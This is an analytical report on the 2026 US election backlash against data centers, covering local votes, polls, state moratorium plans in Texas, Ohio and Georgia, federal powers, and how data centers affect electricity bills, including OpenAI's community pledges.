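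People bring up electricity bills almost everywhere, though that doesn't show how much data centers raise them. Jamil Davis, an organizer for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people mentioned utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on doors. Davis also sees injustice in where companies build. He says they choose Black communities that already have less power to refuse.

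Supporters say a data center brings jobs, investment and property tax revenue. These benefits are real, but they don't always go to the people who live with the noise of its cooling fans. For example, a county can spend the tax revenue on schools ten miles from the site.

OpenAI and its partners can address some of these complaints by paying for power lines, quieter equipment and cooling systems that use less water, but a campus built on several hundred acres of farmland would still replace it. The ballot results don't show how many voters would change their minds if a developer solved the problems with power line costs, noise and water use, because most of the measures covered only whether to allow data centers.

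### Opinion polls

Polls include people in places that held no vote. In May, Gallup found that about 70% of Americans opposed building data centers in their local area. A person can oppose a data center nearby and still want the country to build more, and Altman's remark that the United States has plenty of space appeals to people with that view.

Opposition seems to have grown. A September 2025 poll found that 44% of Americans would welcome a data center nearby (Fortune, 2025). If 70% were opposed by May 2026, support was at most 30%, a drop of at least 14 percentage points. However, the polls asked different questions, so the wording may explain part of the drop.

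In Ohio, a Bowling Green State University poll in October found 71% in favor of a temporary ban on new data center construction. Trapnell's report on the poll omits the exact wording of the question and the number of people asked. People might answer differently if the question said how long the ban would last or mentioned lost tax revenue. Ohio Northern University and the polling firm SurveyUSA surveyed 1,650 adults for another Ohio poll, which would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points if the sample was random. Chance alone could not produce 70% agreement in a divided state, so question wording is the greater source of doubt.

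The NBC News exit poll is the most direct evidence about the election itself. Landymore reported its result as the view of 56% of "Americans", but exit polls question voters, who tend to be older and more interested in politics than the general public. His article omits the full question and the sample size.

The result is also hard to interpret. It combines AI with data centers, so it could include parents worried about chatbots and workers worried about losing their jobs. It doesn't show which side those voters were on. Voters can call several issues major factors, so 56% for this one doesn't mean it mattered more than prices or health care.

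### Whether data centers decided the election

Landymore treats the exit poll and the Democratic victories as parts of the same rebuke. Several winning Democrats, including the governor-elect of Texas, had campaigned against data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". But the AI policy publication Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

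An issue can decide a race only if it changes whom people vote for or whether they vote. Suppose 56 of 100 voters call data centers a major factor, but 50 of those 56 would have voted for the same party anyway. The issue then changed at most six votes, which is far fewer than 56 but possibly enough to decide a close race.

Two days after the election, Democrats had also added a net 262 state legislative seats, with gains in 54 chambers across 33 states, while Republicans had not gained in any chamber. Only ten states had data center measures, so a swing that broad probably had national causes, such as the cost of living or opinions of President Trump, though worries about AI could have added to it anywhere.

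Opposition to data centers also crosses party lines. Majorities of 80% in Ohio towns almost certainly included many Republicans, and some Republican politicians, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, had been raising concerns about data centers since at least 2025. This limits how many votes the issue can move between parties, because a voter who cares about it has no reason to switch if both candidates promise limits.

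Piqua, Ohio, is the clearest case of politicians losing their jobs over data centers. Its voters banned data centers by two to one. They also removed the mayor, the vice mayor and a third commissioner from office for approving a data center for Meta a year earlier. The cause is far less doubtful than in a Senate race, because people were voting on specific officials over a specific decision.

Transformer's conclusion is the better supported of the two. A stronger test would compare voter swings near proposed data centers with those in similar places without one. If the swings were clearly larger near the sites, the issue probably changed votes beyond Piqua and places like it.

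Local officials are unlikely to wait for that evidence. A county commissioner deciding on a rezoning next year will know what happened in Piqua, and may vote no even if data centers changed very few votes for Congress. The effect on those officials could matter more to OpenAI than the 41 results, because the company needs local approval for each new campus it develops.

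## What states and Congress can do to slow construction

A county board can refuse a developer the land for a campus, but state regulators decide whether the campus may connect to the grid or run gas turbines, and state legislators decide whether its owner pays sales tax on the chips. In January, Democrats who promised to pause construction will become governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. OpenAI's first Stargate campus is in Texas, and its two largest planned campuses are in Ohio and Georgia.

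### Who controls what

| Power | Who holds it | Effect on a project already under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City, township or county | Usually none, because the developer has a vested right to finish |
| Grid connections and power contracts | State utility commission, grid operator and utility | Can leave a finished building without power |
| Air, water and stormwater permits | State environmental agency | Can stop any work that still needs a permit |
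| Tax breaks | State legislature and local boards | Raises the cost but doesn't stop the work |
| Power lines between states | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Can delay power from a new line |
| Federal land | The agency that manages the land, under laws passed by Congress | Depends on the lease |

A state has the most power over a half-built project through its grid connection, because the building is useless without electricity. Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026) warned that a Texas order in August would disrupt projects already under way. It asked whether lenders would have to keep funding a data center once its power supply became uncertain, and what would happen to a project that had a utility's promise of service but no physical connection yet.

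A developer can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building a gas plant on its own site, but the plant needs an air permit. The offices that issue these permits often answer to the governor, as Thomas (2026) points out in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, written for the project tracker Cleanview. A governor with influence over both the utility commission and the environmental agency can therefore obstruct both grid connections and on-site plants.

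Texas counties have unusually little power to regulate development. The Texas Tribune counted at least 248 planned data centers in the state, nearly half of them outside city limits. Hill County adopted a one-year moratorium anyway in May, apparently the first in Texas, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But in many rural areas, only the state can stop a project.

FERC has little authority over the main Texas grid because that grid lies almost entirely within one state. Elsewhere, FERC regulates the long-distance lines that a large campus may need, and it can set rules for data centers that connect directly to a power plant.

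Local governments have less control over construction on federal land. Public infrastructure there is generally exempt from local zoning, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants much tighter limits on data centers. It is less clear how far the exemption covers a private company's building. Part of OpenAI's campus in Pike County, Ohio, is on federal land, but the campus's gas plants would normally still need state air permits.

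### Abbott's pause in Texas

Texas has already tried a pause. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had courted the industry for years, but in August he ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the main Texas grid. The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), was considering connection requests for more than 474 GW, 90% of it for data centers, compared with the state's record demand of 91.1 GW.

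Most of those 474 GW will probably never be built, since a developer can file requests at several places and build at one. Cleanview counts 88.4 GW of planned data centers in Texas. An audit is partly meant to find out which projects are real, though Abbott's also covered tax incentives, water, noise and ownership.

Abbott's order did not affect operating data centers, according to the law firm Linklaters. KERA News reported in *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) that the order could delay about 300 large projects but did not cover many others. On 21 September he went further and told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) not to issue permits to data centers until the reviews of their power and water use were complete.

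Some permits got through anyway because the agency's electronic system approved them automatically. After two advocacy groups noticed this in October, the TCEQ suspended 17 construction approvals and switched to paper applications (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The agency evidently thought it could withdraw an approval that a developer already held, at least temporarily.

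On 13 November, ten days after losing the election to Gina Hinojosa, Abbott let the permits resume. His office told the TCEQ that ERCOT had finished collecting information. ERCOT had answers from 433 of 465 large users but does not plan to publish its findings until 10 December. The utility commission plans to discuss them on 17 December. Mesa's account covers only the environmental permits, so the August halt on grid approvals may still be in force.

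A governor can end a pause as easily as he can start one. Hinojosa had predicted that Abbott would lift the pause right after the election, and she was off by nine days. One of the first approvals after the pause was for a gas plant of about 750 MW at SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center in South Texas.

### Hinojosa's demands

Hinojosa campaigned for an "immediate moratorium" to last until the legislature adopted protections. She used the phrase on *Data Centers*, a page on her campaign website, where she demanded that Abbott issue an executive order and call a special session. She cannot issue an order herself until she takes office on 19 January. By then, developers will have had about nine weeks since Abbott's notice to get permits.

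She wants a law that would:

- require data center companies to hire skilled, licensed union workers;
- ban the use of non-disclosure agreements;
- make companies prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water, including hidden costs;
- end all subsidies to data center companies;
- make a data center's water contract unenforceable if it threatens a community's supply;
- give Texans a say in whether and how data centers come to their communities.

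Bickerton (2026) sets out these demands in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. The Texas Tribune reported that her July proposals would also have let local officials negotiate with developers or reject new projects. That would be a large change for the counties, and probably the hardest demand for a company to meet by spending money.

Published accounts differ on how long her moratorium would last. KFYI's *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (2026) reports that it would end when the legislative session starts in January. But the session opens on 12 January, a week before she takes office, so the moratorium would end before she could impose it. Her statement to KTAB News that it would stay "until we pass those laws" makes more sense. She again tied the halt to new laws at a news conference on 5 November, saying the state had to stop "until we have those protections", as Quasim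 reported in *Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa vows to halt data center expansion* (2026).

She has since tried to reassure business. She told CNN that she doesn't hate data centers but hates "the way they are taking advantage of Texas".

### What she can do alone

Hinojosa can replace Abbott's directives with her own on her first day. She can also choose which commissioners chair the TCEQ and the utility commission. She can nominate new commissioners only as seats open, and the Republican-controlled Senate must confirm them.

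A governor's power to freeze permits is weaker than it looks. Abbott's letters worked because commissioners he had appointed chose to follow them. They may be less willing to follow a Democrat, and they could say the law requires them to decide applications on their merits. A developer whose application met every requirement could ask a court to order a decision. Abbott's permit freeze lasted less than eight weeks, which was probably too short for the courts to settle whether he had the power to impose it.

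Hinojosa has argued that a governor can act more directly, saying in July that Abbott had the "sole unique authority" to impose a moratorium by emergency executive order, Courier Texas reported. Texas law gives a governor's executive orders the force of law during a declared disaster. To use that power, she would have to tie data centers to an emergency, such as a threatened power shortage. Developers would reply that projects still years from opening are not a disaster. Her case would be stronger for a short halt on grid connections than for an open-ended ban on building.

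### What needs the legislature

Only the legislature can end the tax break or create permanent labor and disclosure rules. Democrats will control the Texas House and Republicans will keep the Senate (Cobler, 2026, *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*), where their majority is 19 to 12. A bill must pass both chambers and then get either Hinojosa's signature or enough votes to override her veto.

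The demand most likely to succeed is ending the tax break. When Texas created it thirteen years ago, lawmakers expected it to cost at most $14 million in the coming two-year budget. The state now expects to give up more than $3 billion in 2028 and 2029, about 200 times as much, according to *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state* (Gainey, 2026). Abbott, who signed an expansion of the tax break in 2015, called for its removal in June.

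A week after the election, Senator Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, announced a bill to repeal tax exemptions (KXXV, *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions*, 2026). Twenty-three senators support it, including at least 11 Republicans, since Democrats will hold only 12 seats.

Bills that pass in the spring generally take effect on 1 September 2027, but under the Texas constitution two-thirds of each chamber can vote to make a law effective sooner. That requires 21 of the 31 senators and 100 of the 150 House members. Huffman's bill has enough support in the Senate if her backers agree to an earlier date.

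Repeal could be expensive for companies but would not stop any construction. The state sales tax is 6.25%, so a company that lost the exemption would pay about $1.6 billion more on $25 billion of chips, and it would pay the tax again each time it replaced them. OpenAI's partners would lose less if the legislature let existing projects keep the exemption, which the state granted for 20 years.

A union labor requirement is much less likely to pass in a Republican Senate. Protection for household bills should be easier to pass, since Abbott also demanded that data centers pay their own way. The Texas Tribune described a growing divide among Texas Republicans. Many of the party's rural voters live near proposed sites. In an August poll by the University of Texas and the Texas Politics Project, 57% of registered voters opposed a data center in their community and 30% supported one.

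A moratorium that held until new laws passed would give Hinojosa bargaining power, because Republicans who wanted construction to resume would have a reason to compromise. The regular session lasts 140 days, to 31 May, and after that she would have to call a special session. Analysts at TD Cowen, an investment firm, think Abbott's decision to resume permits has made an early deal less likely, because Democrats will now press her to take a firmer stand.

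### Whether existing permits would be exempt

Hinojosa told KTAB that her moratorium would apply to "any new permits". Under that wording, a developer that already has every permit it needs could keep building. But during the campaign she also spoke of halting "any approvals for any data centers", which could include the final approval to connect a finished building.

Few large projects get all their permits at once. A company may have permission to clear land and pour concrete but still need an air permit for its turbines, or a stormwater permit for the next group of buildings. A halt on new permits would let it finish the first buildings and then leave it waiting for the rest of its permits. A Texas agency may also reconsider a permit after issuing it, as the suspension of 17 approvals in October shows, although it had issued those permits in breach of an order already in force.

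Connecting to the grid is again the harder problem. If Hinojosa's appointees stopped ERCOT from connecting new sites, a developer could lawfully complete a data center but have no power for it. If the developer had already borrowed and spent $5 billion at 8% interest, a halt from 19 January to 1 September would add about $250 million in interest.

### OpenAI's exposure in Texas

CNN has reported that a quarter of the country's planned AI buildout is in Texas, and Cleanview puts the state's share of planned capacity at about 23%. OpenAI's exposure is different because some of its Texas capacity is already running or nearly complete.

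Abilene is operating, although parts of the campus were still under construction in late August. The Texas Tribune reported in the spring that OpenAI's site in Milam County was due for completion later this year. If it is finished on time, a January halt on new permits would hardly affect it. Later stages of either campus, or the less advanced site in Shackelford County, would be more vulnerable. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the permits at these sites to determine how many more they need.

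The indirect effect on OpenAI could be larger. Baird, an investment bank, named Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that a Texas moratorium could hurt, and OpenAI rents computing capacity from both. The Texas Tribune (2026) listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft alongside OpenAI as companies behind planned projects in West and Central Texas, so a moratorium would also delay OpenAI's suppliers and competitors. If Texas projects opened late, every AI company would compete for space in the remaining states, and rents there would probably rise.

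OpenAI tried to improve its position in Texas before the election with a letter to Abbott dated 7 August, signed by Uday Ruddarraju, its technology chief for computing. OpenAI (2026) thanked Abbott for setting clear expectations and promised to pay for the infrastructure its projects require without shifting the costs to households or small businesses. It also said it would work to support new power plants, use efficient cooling such as closed loops, limit noise and traffic, and give accurate information about its use of power, water and public incentives.

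OpenAI's promise about costs applies to "OpenAI-developed projects", but partners such as Oracle and SB Energy are building the company's current Texas campuses. Under a strict reading, the promise may not cover any of those campuses. OpenAI could remove the doubt by extending the promise to every site where it is the main tenant.

The letter meets some of Hinojosa's demands better than others. OpenAI's position on household bills is close to hers, and its later decision to stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials answers part of her complaint about secrecy. But in the letter OpenAI did not mention union labor or offer to give up tax breaks, and it promised to listen to communities early but not to let them reject a project. It also wrote that its existing practices largely matched the state's standards, so it was offering Abbott few new concessions.

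### Ohio, Georgia and other states

Estimates of how many states may pause construction range from nine to twelve. Cleanview counts nine whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, 41% of the US total. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* puts the number at twelve, based on statements by the winning or leading candidates. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that twelve of 34 elected governors (35%) supported a ban or moratorium. The counts probably differ because the sources use different standards for how firm a statement must be.

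The Information's list includes at least five of the six states where OpenAI has announced sites.

| State | OpenAI sites | What the next governor has promised | Legislature after the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Abilene, Milam County, Shackelford County | Halt on new permits until new protections pass | Democrats gained the House; Republicans kept the Senate |
| Ohio | Pike County | Halt unless developers meet conditions | Republicans kept both chambers |
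| Georgia | Effingham County | Temporary pause on new construction | House undecided on 5 November |
| Michigan | Saline Township | Called for a pause | Democrats gained the House |
| New Mexico | Doña Ana County | Called for a pause | Neither chamber changed party |

Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants a "conditional moratorium" under which developers could build if they paid all their utility costs, used union labor, met environmental standards and supplied their own energy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported most of these terms in *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*. SB Energy's plan for new gas plants in Pike County might meet the energy condition but might not meet the environmental one.

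Acton had not said by Election Day whether she would act by executive order. Republican legislators have dismissed her plan, so a new law is unlikely without large changes. She can still block bills she opposes. Republicans lost their supermajority in the Ohio House, according to Bonatesta, so they would need some Democratic votes to override her veto.

Georgia could be a more immediate problem for OpenAI. Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has called for "a pause on all new construction" while the state studies the effects on electricity bills, communities and the environment. The Effingham campus is still at an early stage, so it would be an obvious candidate for a pause. OpenAI needs its first power there in 2028, and a year's delay would leave it little time to finish the first buildings.

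Democrats also won a 3–2 majority on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which sets the terms that Georgia Power offers data centers. The state has already approved the utility's agreement with OpenAI, and the new commissioners would find it hard to undo. They would have more influence over later contracts and any new power plants that the utility asks customers to help pay for.

Republicans blocked attempts to pause Georgia's data center tax breaks in each of the past two years, as Hansen (2026) noted in *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* Hansen also quoted Brionté McCorkle, who leads the advocacy group Georgia Conservation Voters and thinks dislike of data centers is a proxy for worry about the cost of living. If she is right, a pause that didn't address bills would not satisfy voters for long.

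New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, halted new hyperscale data centers. Wisconsin could also change its rules, since Democrats won both legislative chambers. Two campuses for OpenAI are under development there.

Most of these pledges concern new construction. Cleanview counts 56.7 GW of capacity already being built nationwide, which it considers less exposed. The pledges would therefore affect OpenAI mainly from 2028, when the company expects the first power at the Effingham and Pike County sites.

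### What the new Congress can pass

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on building or upgrading data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. They would go further than the governors by including upgrades, which could make it hard for OpenAI to expand even at Abilene. In June, more than 520 organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium on new construction, according to Courier Texas' *Texas’ data center reckoning is here*.

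Congress is very unlikely to pass a national ban or moratorium on data center construction. Data Center Watch reviewed the positions of 393 winning congressional candidates and found that 16% supported a ban or moratorium, including 23% of the Democrats and 3% of the Republicans. Some of these candidates supported only state or local action, so fewer than 16% supported a national one.

Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. Democrats had 54 seats on 5 November, with two undecided, so even if they won both they would need at least four Republican senators to reach 60. If Congress passed a bill to slow construction, President Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators to reach 67.

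A milder law is more likely to pass. Another 62% of the winners supported regulation or conditions on development, so 78% favored some limits, more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. But "regulation" can mean anything from publishing water use to paying for power plants. Many members who support it in general will oppose a particular bill, especially Republicans whom Trump asks to vote no.

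*Newsweek* found that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them (Bickerton). This may encourage some supporters who kept their seats to change position. But the finding is weak evidence that members lost because of their position, since Republicans were probably more likely to support data centers and many of them lost for other reasons.

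Congress has some power it can use without passing a new law. In July 2025, Trump ordered his administration to speed up federal permits for data centers and start a program of financial support for them. The AI Now Institute points out that Congress controls federal spending and can put conditions on it. Either chamber can refuse to fund the program without having to override a veto, though a fight over a larger spending bill could shut down parts of the government. Committees can also hold hearings and demand documents from OpenAI and its partners.

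### Trump and state rules

Trump wants faster construction. His administration has offered federal land to data center developers, and the Energy Department named 16 sites in April 2025. It has also let companies deduct the full cost of equipment from taxable income in the year they buy it. Abbott turned against the industry this summer, but Trump did not, and Mesa describes the president as mocking the industry's critics.

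In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to draft a national AI law that would override state AI laws. The AI Now Institute sees this as a threat to state control over data centers, but the order tells officials not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from "generally applicable permitting reforms". Such reforms could still greatly limit states' ability to slow construction if Congress set a deadline for state permits.

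An executive order cannot cancel a Texas permit rule or a county's zoning. Trump would need Congress to pass a law overriding such rules, and the Republican-controlled Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025. Democrats who won partly by promising limits on data centers have little reason to support such a law in 2027, except perhaps in exchange for strong federal rules.

Trump could try to use emergency powers instead, for example by arguing that national security requires a particular data center. The AI Now Institute wants Congress to state that he cannot use them to override local zoning and permits. If he did, opponents would almost certainly sue, and a lender might not want to finance a campus that would be illegal if they won.

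### The case for a pause

Supporters of slowing construction argue that companies are building faster than governments can write rules. A data center may run for decades, so mistakes about its power supply, water or location are hard to correct. In August, Adrian Shelley of the consumer group Public Citizen asked a Texas House committee for an immediate moratorium and a special session. *Data Centers* (Shelley, 2026) also calls for steps to ensure that data centers and the power plants beside them get the right air permits.

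A pause on new data centers would give Texas time to set a noise limit before companies build more of them, but it would not make existing ones quieter. *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (Hinojosa campaign, 2026) quotes Cheryl Shadden, a nurse practitioner who lives across the road from a data center in Granbury. She says her community hears noise day and night.

The AI Now Institute argues for a national pause on the grounds that local limits push projects into neighboring areas. It cites a data center project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affected the same air and water. Higher electricity costs can also spread across a utility's whole region, including to towns that refused the data center. A national pause would prevent companies from moving projects to another state.

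### The case against a pause

Opponents of a moratorium mainly argue that jobs and investment would go elsewhere. A councilwoman makes this argument in the City of San Antonio's *District 9 Councilwoman Opposes Data Center Moratorium*, adding that data centers keep providing work after construction through maintenance, security and equipment replacement. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says Texas became a national leader in digital infrastructure because it is friendly to business.

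Developers also point to property taxes. One told commissioners in Hood County, Texas, that it might add $5 billion to $20 billion to the county's tax base. Even $5 billion would be a large addition for a rural county, although the wide range suggests the company didn't yet know what it would build. Some commissioners doubted the benefits because data centers employ few people once construction ends.

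Both sides expect a company that meets a local ban to build somewhere else. Opponents of a ban conclude that Texas should not act alone, while the AI Now Institute concludes that the whole country should act together. A national pause would address the worry about losing jobs to Ohio or Georgia, but not Abbott's 2025 argument that America must stay at the forefront of AI, because companies could still build abroad.

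The effect of a moratorium also depends on whether legislators pass new laws while it lasts. Abbott's freeze delayed projects for weeks but ended before ERCOT had published its audit or Texas had changed any law, so developers bore the cost of the delay and residents gained no lasting protection. Hinojosa called a temporary moratorium without new laws "a scam". Her own moratorium would be open to the same criticism if the House and Senate failed to agree on legislation by the end of May.

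## Electricity bills and OpenAI's promises to host communities

The governors-elect of Texas and Ohio both want data center developers to cover the cost of their own power before building continues. OpenAI promised on 5 November to cover this cost at future campuses that it owns and operates. The promise is part of its National Community Compact, which also includes promises on water, noise, secrecy and jobs. The energy promise would prevent some but not all increases in other customers' bills, because a data center affects bills in several ways.

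### How a data center changes other people's bills

A household's bill covers electricity and the fixed costs of delivering it, such as lines and substations. Many utilities buy power on a wholesale market, where the price depends on supply and demand. Others, including Georgia Power, own many of their power plants and recover the cost through rates that a state commission oversees.

A new data center can raise bills in three ways:

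- Wholesale prices go up. Grid operators use the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant they need sets the price for all of them. If a campus forces them to run a costlier plant, every buyer pays more.
- All customers share the cost of new equipment. A utility may build lines and plants mainly for the data center but spread the cost across everyone's rates.
- The developer cancels the project after the utility has built for it. The remaining customers then pay for equipment that nobody needs.

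A data center can also lower other customers' bills. Utilities size their systems for the few hours of highest demand, so much of their equipment is partly idle for the rest of the year. If the data center can use that spare capacity without the utility building more, its payments cover part of the fixed costs and reduce everyone else's share.

Suppose a utility's customers use 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. One MWh is the electricity that a 1 MW machine uses in an hour. The utility's fixed costs are $500 million a year, or $50 per MWh, and wholesale power costs $40 per MWh. A household that uses 10 MWh a year pays $900. A 285 MW data center then opens, runs day and night, and adds 2.5 million MWh a year. It pays the same rates as other customers. If it needs new lines and substations, they cost $150 million a year.

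| Situation | Fixed costs per MWh | Wholesale power per MWh | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $50 | $40 | $900 |
| The data center uses spare capacity | $40 | $40 | $800 |
| All customers share the cost of new equipment | $52 | $40 | $920 |
| The data center pays for all the new equipment, but wholesale prices rise | $40 | $55 | $950 |
| The utility builds the equipment and the developer cancels | $65 | $40 | $1,050 |

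The household saves $100 if the utility has spare capacity. The household loses the most if the developer cancels, because fixed costs have risen and no new customer is sharing them.

The $950 bill matters most for OpenAI's promise. In that case, the data center pays for every line built for it and helps pay for the old ones, but the household still pays $50 more than before. The extra money goes to the owners of power plants, who receive $55 per MWh for electricity they used to sell for $40.

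### Measurements from the mid-Atlantic and other states

The clearest evidence of higher bills comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 states, from New Jersey to parts of Illinois. PJM pays power plants for electricity and for promising to be available when demand peaks. It sets the price of these promises, known as capacity, by auction. The price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024, $270 for the next year and $329 for the year after that. For the year starting in June 2027, it is $333. A price cap held down the last two prices.

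Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated these auctions without the demand from data centers. It estimated that data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the July 2024 auction. Across that auction and the next two, the last held in December 2025, it attributed $23.1 billion to data centers, or about half of the total. That equals about $115 a year for three years for each person in the region, though businesses, including the data centers themselves, pay much of it.

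These estimates depend on forecasts. The auctions take place before the year they cover, so some of the forecast demand came from data centers that had not opened and may never open. The calculation also leaves supply unchanged, but power companies might have closed more old plants if they had expected less demand. Even so, the effect would be small only if data centers accounted for far less of the increase than Monitoring Analytics estimated.

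Nationwide, however, retail electricity prices tended to rise less from 2019 to 2024 in states where demand grew more. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle reported this in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025).

The two findings are compatible. Many states had spare capacity in those years, so new customers helped pay for existing equipment. PJM's later auctions took place when supply was short. A region can go from spare capacity to shortage within a few years if data centers open faster than power plants, so low bills in the past are not good evidence of how the next 10 GW will affect bills.

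OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, is in PJM's territory. Its total power supply of about 11 GW would equal roughly 7% of PJM's peak demand in 2025. The effect on prices will depend largely on whether new power plants start running before the computers do. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to rely mostly on existing infrastructure.

Georgia Power expects a typical household to save $102 a year from 2029, partly because data centers and other large customers will help cover the utility's fixed costs. The forecast depends on those customers arriving, and Georgia Power has a strong interest in it. The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026) describes attracting data centers as the utility's strategy for raising its earnings, and reports that customers have already had to pay for cost overruns at its nuclear plants.

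### Tariffs, assurances and flexible load

Utilities and regulators have several ways to protect other customers, and each works on different costs.

| Remedy | Higher wholesale prices | Shared cost of new equipment | Canceled projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-load tariff | Little effect | Prevents it if the rates cover the full cost | Covers part of the cost through minimum payments |
| Financial assurance | No effect | No effect | Covers the cost up to the amount posted |
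| Flexible load | Limits the rise at times of peak demand | Reduces the equipment needed | Leaves less equipment to pay for |
| New power plants that the data center pays for | Prevents it if the plants open in time | Covers the plants but not the lines | Depends on who owns the plants |

A large-load tariff is a separate set of rates and contract terms for very large users. Ohio's utility commission approved one for AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. After AEP Ohio asked developers to commit to these terms, requests for power fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests many of the original requests were speculative. A tariff can therefore save money by keeping the utility from planning equipment for data centers that were unlikely to open.

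A financial assurance is money or a guarantee that the developer posts in advance. If the developer cancels a campus after a utility has spent $3 billion on equipment for it, and the utility holds an assurance of $1 billion, its other customers could still owe $2 billion. A letter of credit from a large bank is worth more than OpenAI's own guarantee, because OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating and might be short of money for the same reason that it canceled the project.

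Flexible load means cutting the power a data center draws from the grid when the grid is strained. Operators can pause training, send customers' requests to another site, or switch to batteries or diesel generators, though the generators pollute the air nearby. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that the US grid could take on about 76 GW of new demand without new plants if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity. The grid has this much room because utilities build it to meet demand in a few extreme hours.

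OpenAI's contract for its Effingham County campus includes all of these remedies except new plants of its own. Georgia Power says OpenAI will pay the full cost of its service, provide financial assurances and meet the long-term contract requirements in rules that the state's Public Service Commission first approved in January 2025. The utility will be able to cut deliveries by up to 1,000 MW, or 31% of the campus's power.

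Georgia Power says this arrangement will let it build less generation for future growth. If new plants cost $2 million per MW, for example, avoiding 1,000 MW would save $2 billion. The arrangement is stronger than a promise by OpenAI to reduce its use, because the utility controls the supply. But Georgia Power has not published the contract terms, so outsiders can't check how often it may cut OpenAI's power or how much money OpenAI has posted.

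### From the January pledge to the November Compact

OpenAI first made national promises of this kind in January 2026, in its Stargate Community pledge. It announced the Compact, along with proposals for lawmakers, in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's own summary of the terms.

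| Subject | January 2026 pledge | November 2026 Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Every Stargate site, including those that partners build | Future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates |
| Energy costs | OpenAI pays its own way so that its operations don't raise residents' prices | OpenAI pays the full cost of its electricity and the infrastructure to serve it |
| Canceled or delayed projects | No promise | Financial assurances before major spending |
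| Water | Closed-loop or low-water cooling | The same preference, plus a water plan for each campus |
| Site-level water and electricity use | No promise | OpenAI publishes both |
| Noise | No promise | Independent studies before operations and every year afterward |
| Construction plans | No promise | OpenAI publishes them |
| NDAs with public officials | No promise | None, with exceptions |
| Jobs | Training academies and work with unions | Published job forecasts and yearly figures on hiring and apprenticeships |
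| Public reporting | A local plan for each site | A yearly progress report and a permanent local contact |

Most of OpenAI's new promises are to publish information. Before November, OpenAI had made no national promise to residents near Stargate sites that it would publish noise levels or power use.

The energy promise has become more precise but also narrower. In January, OpenAI committed to paying its own way "so that our operations don't increase your electricity prices", which promises a result, while the summary of the Compact lists the costs that OpenAI will pay. The data center in the example above, which paid for all its equipment while wholesale prices rose, would have met the November promise but not the January one.

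The protection also varies by site in OpenAI's January examples. In Milam County, Texas, SB Energy plans to build new generation and storage to supply most of the campus's power. In Wisconsin, Oracle and Vantage are working with a utility on solar power and batteries, and a special rate is supposed to cover all the power infrastructure. In Michigan, the Saline Township campus will use DTE's existing plants plus a new battery that the project pays for. Batteries store electricity but don't generate it, so the Saline arrangement offers the weakest protection against higher prices. OpenAI said the arrangement should have no impact on existing customers' rates, which the state's attorney general disputes.

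*OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that OpenAI will reduce power use at its campuses when electricity demand is especially high. In January, OpenAI had said only that it would work with utilities on ways to do this.

### Water, electricity and noise

Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same water, like a car radiator. OpenAI says its Abilene campus will use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. Once the cooling system at its Effingham campus is full, the company expects the campus to need about as much water as an office building with the same number of workers.

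This addresses much of the worry about water. But cooling systems that release heat through fans instead of evaporating water generally use more electricity, especially on hot days, when the grid is often short of power. The fans also make noise. Neighbors may notice the electricity use and noise more than water use.

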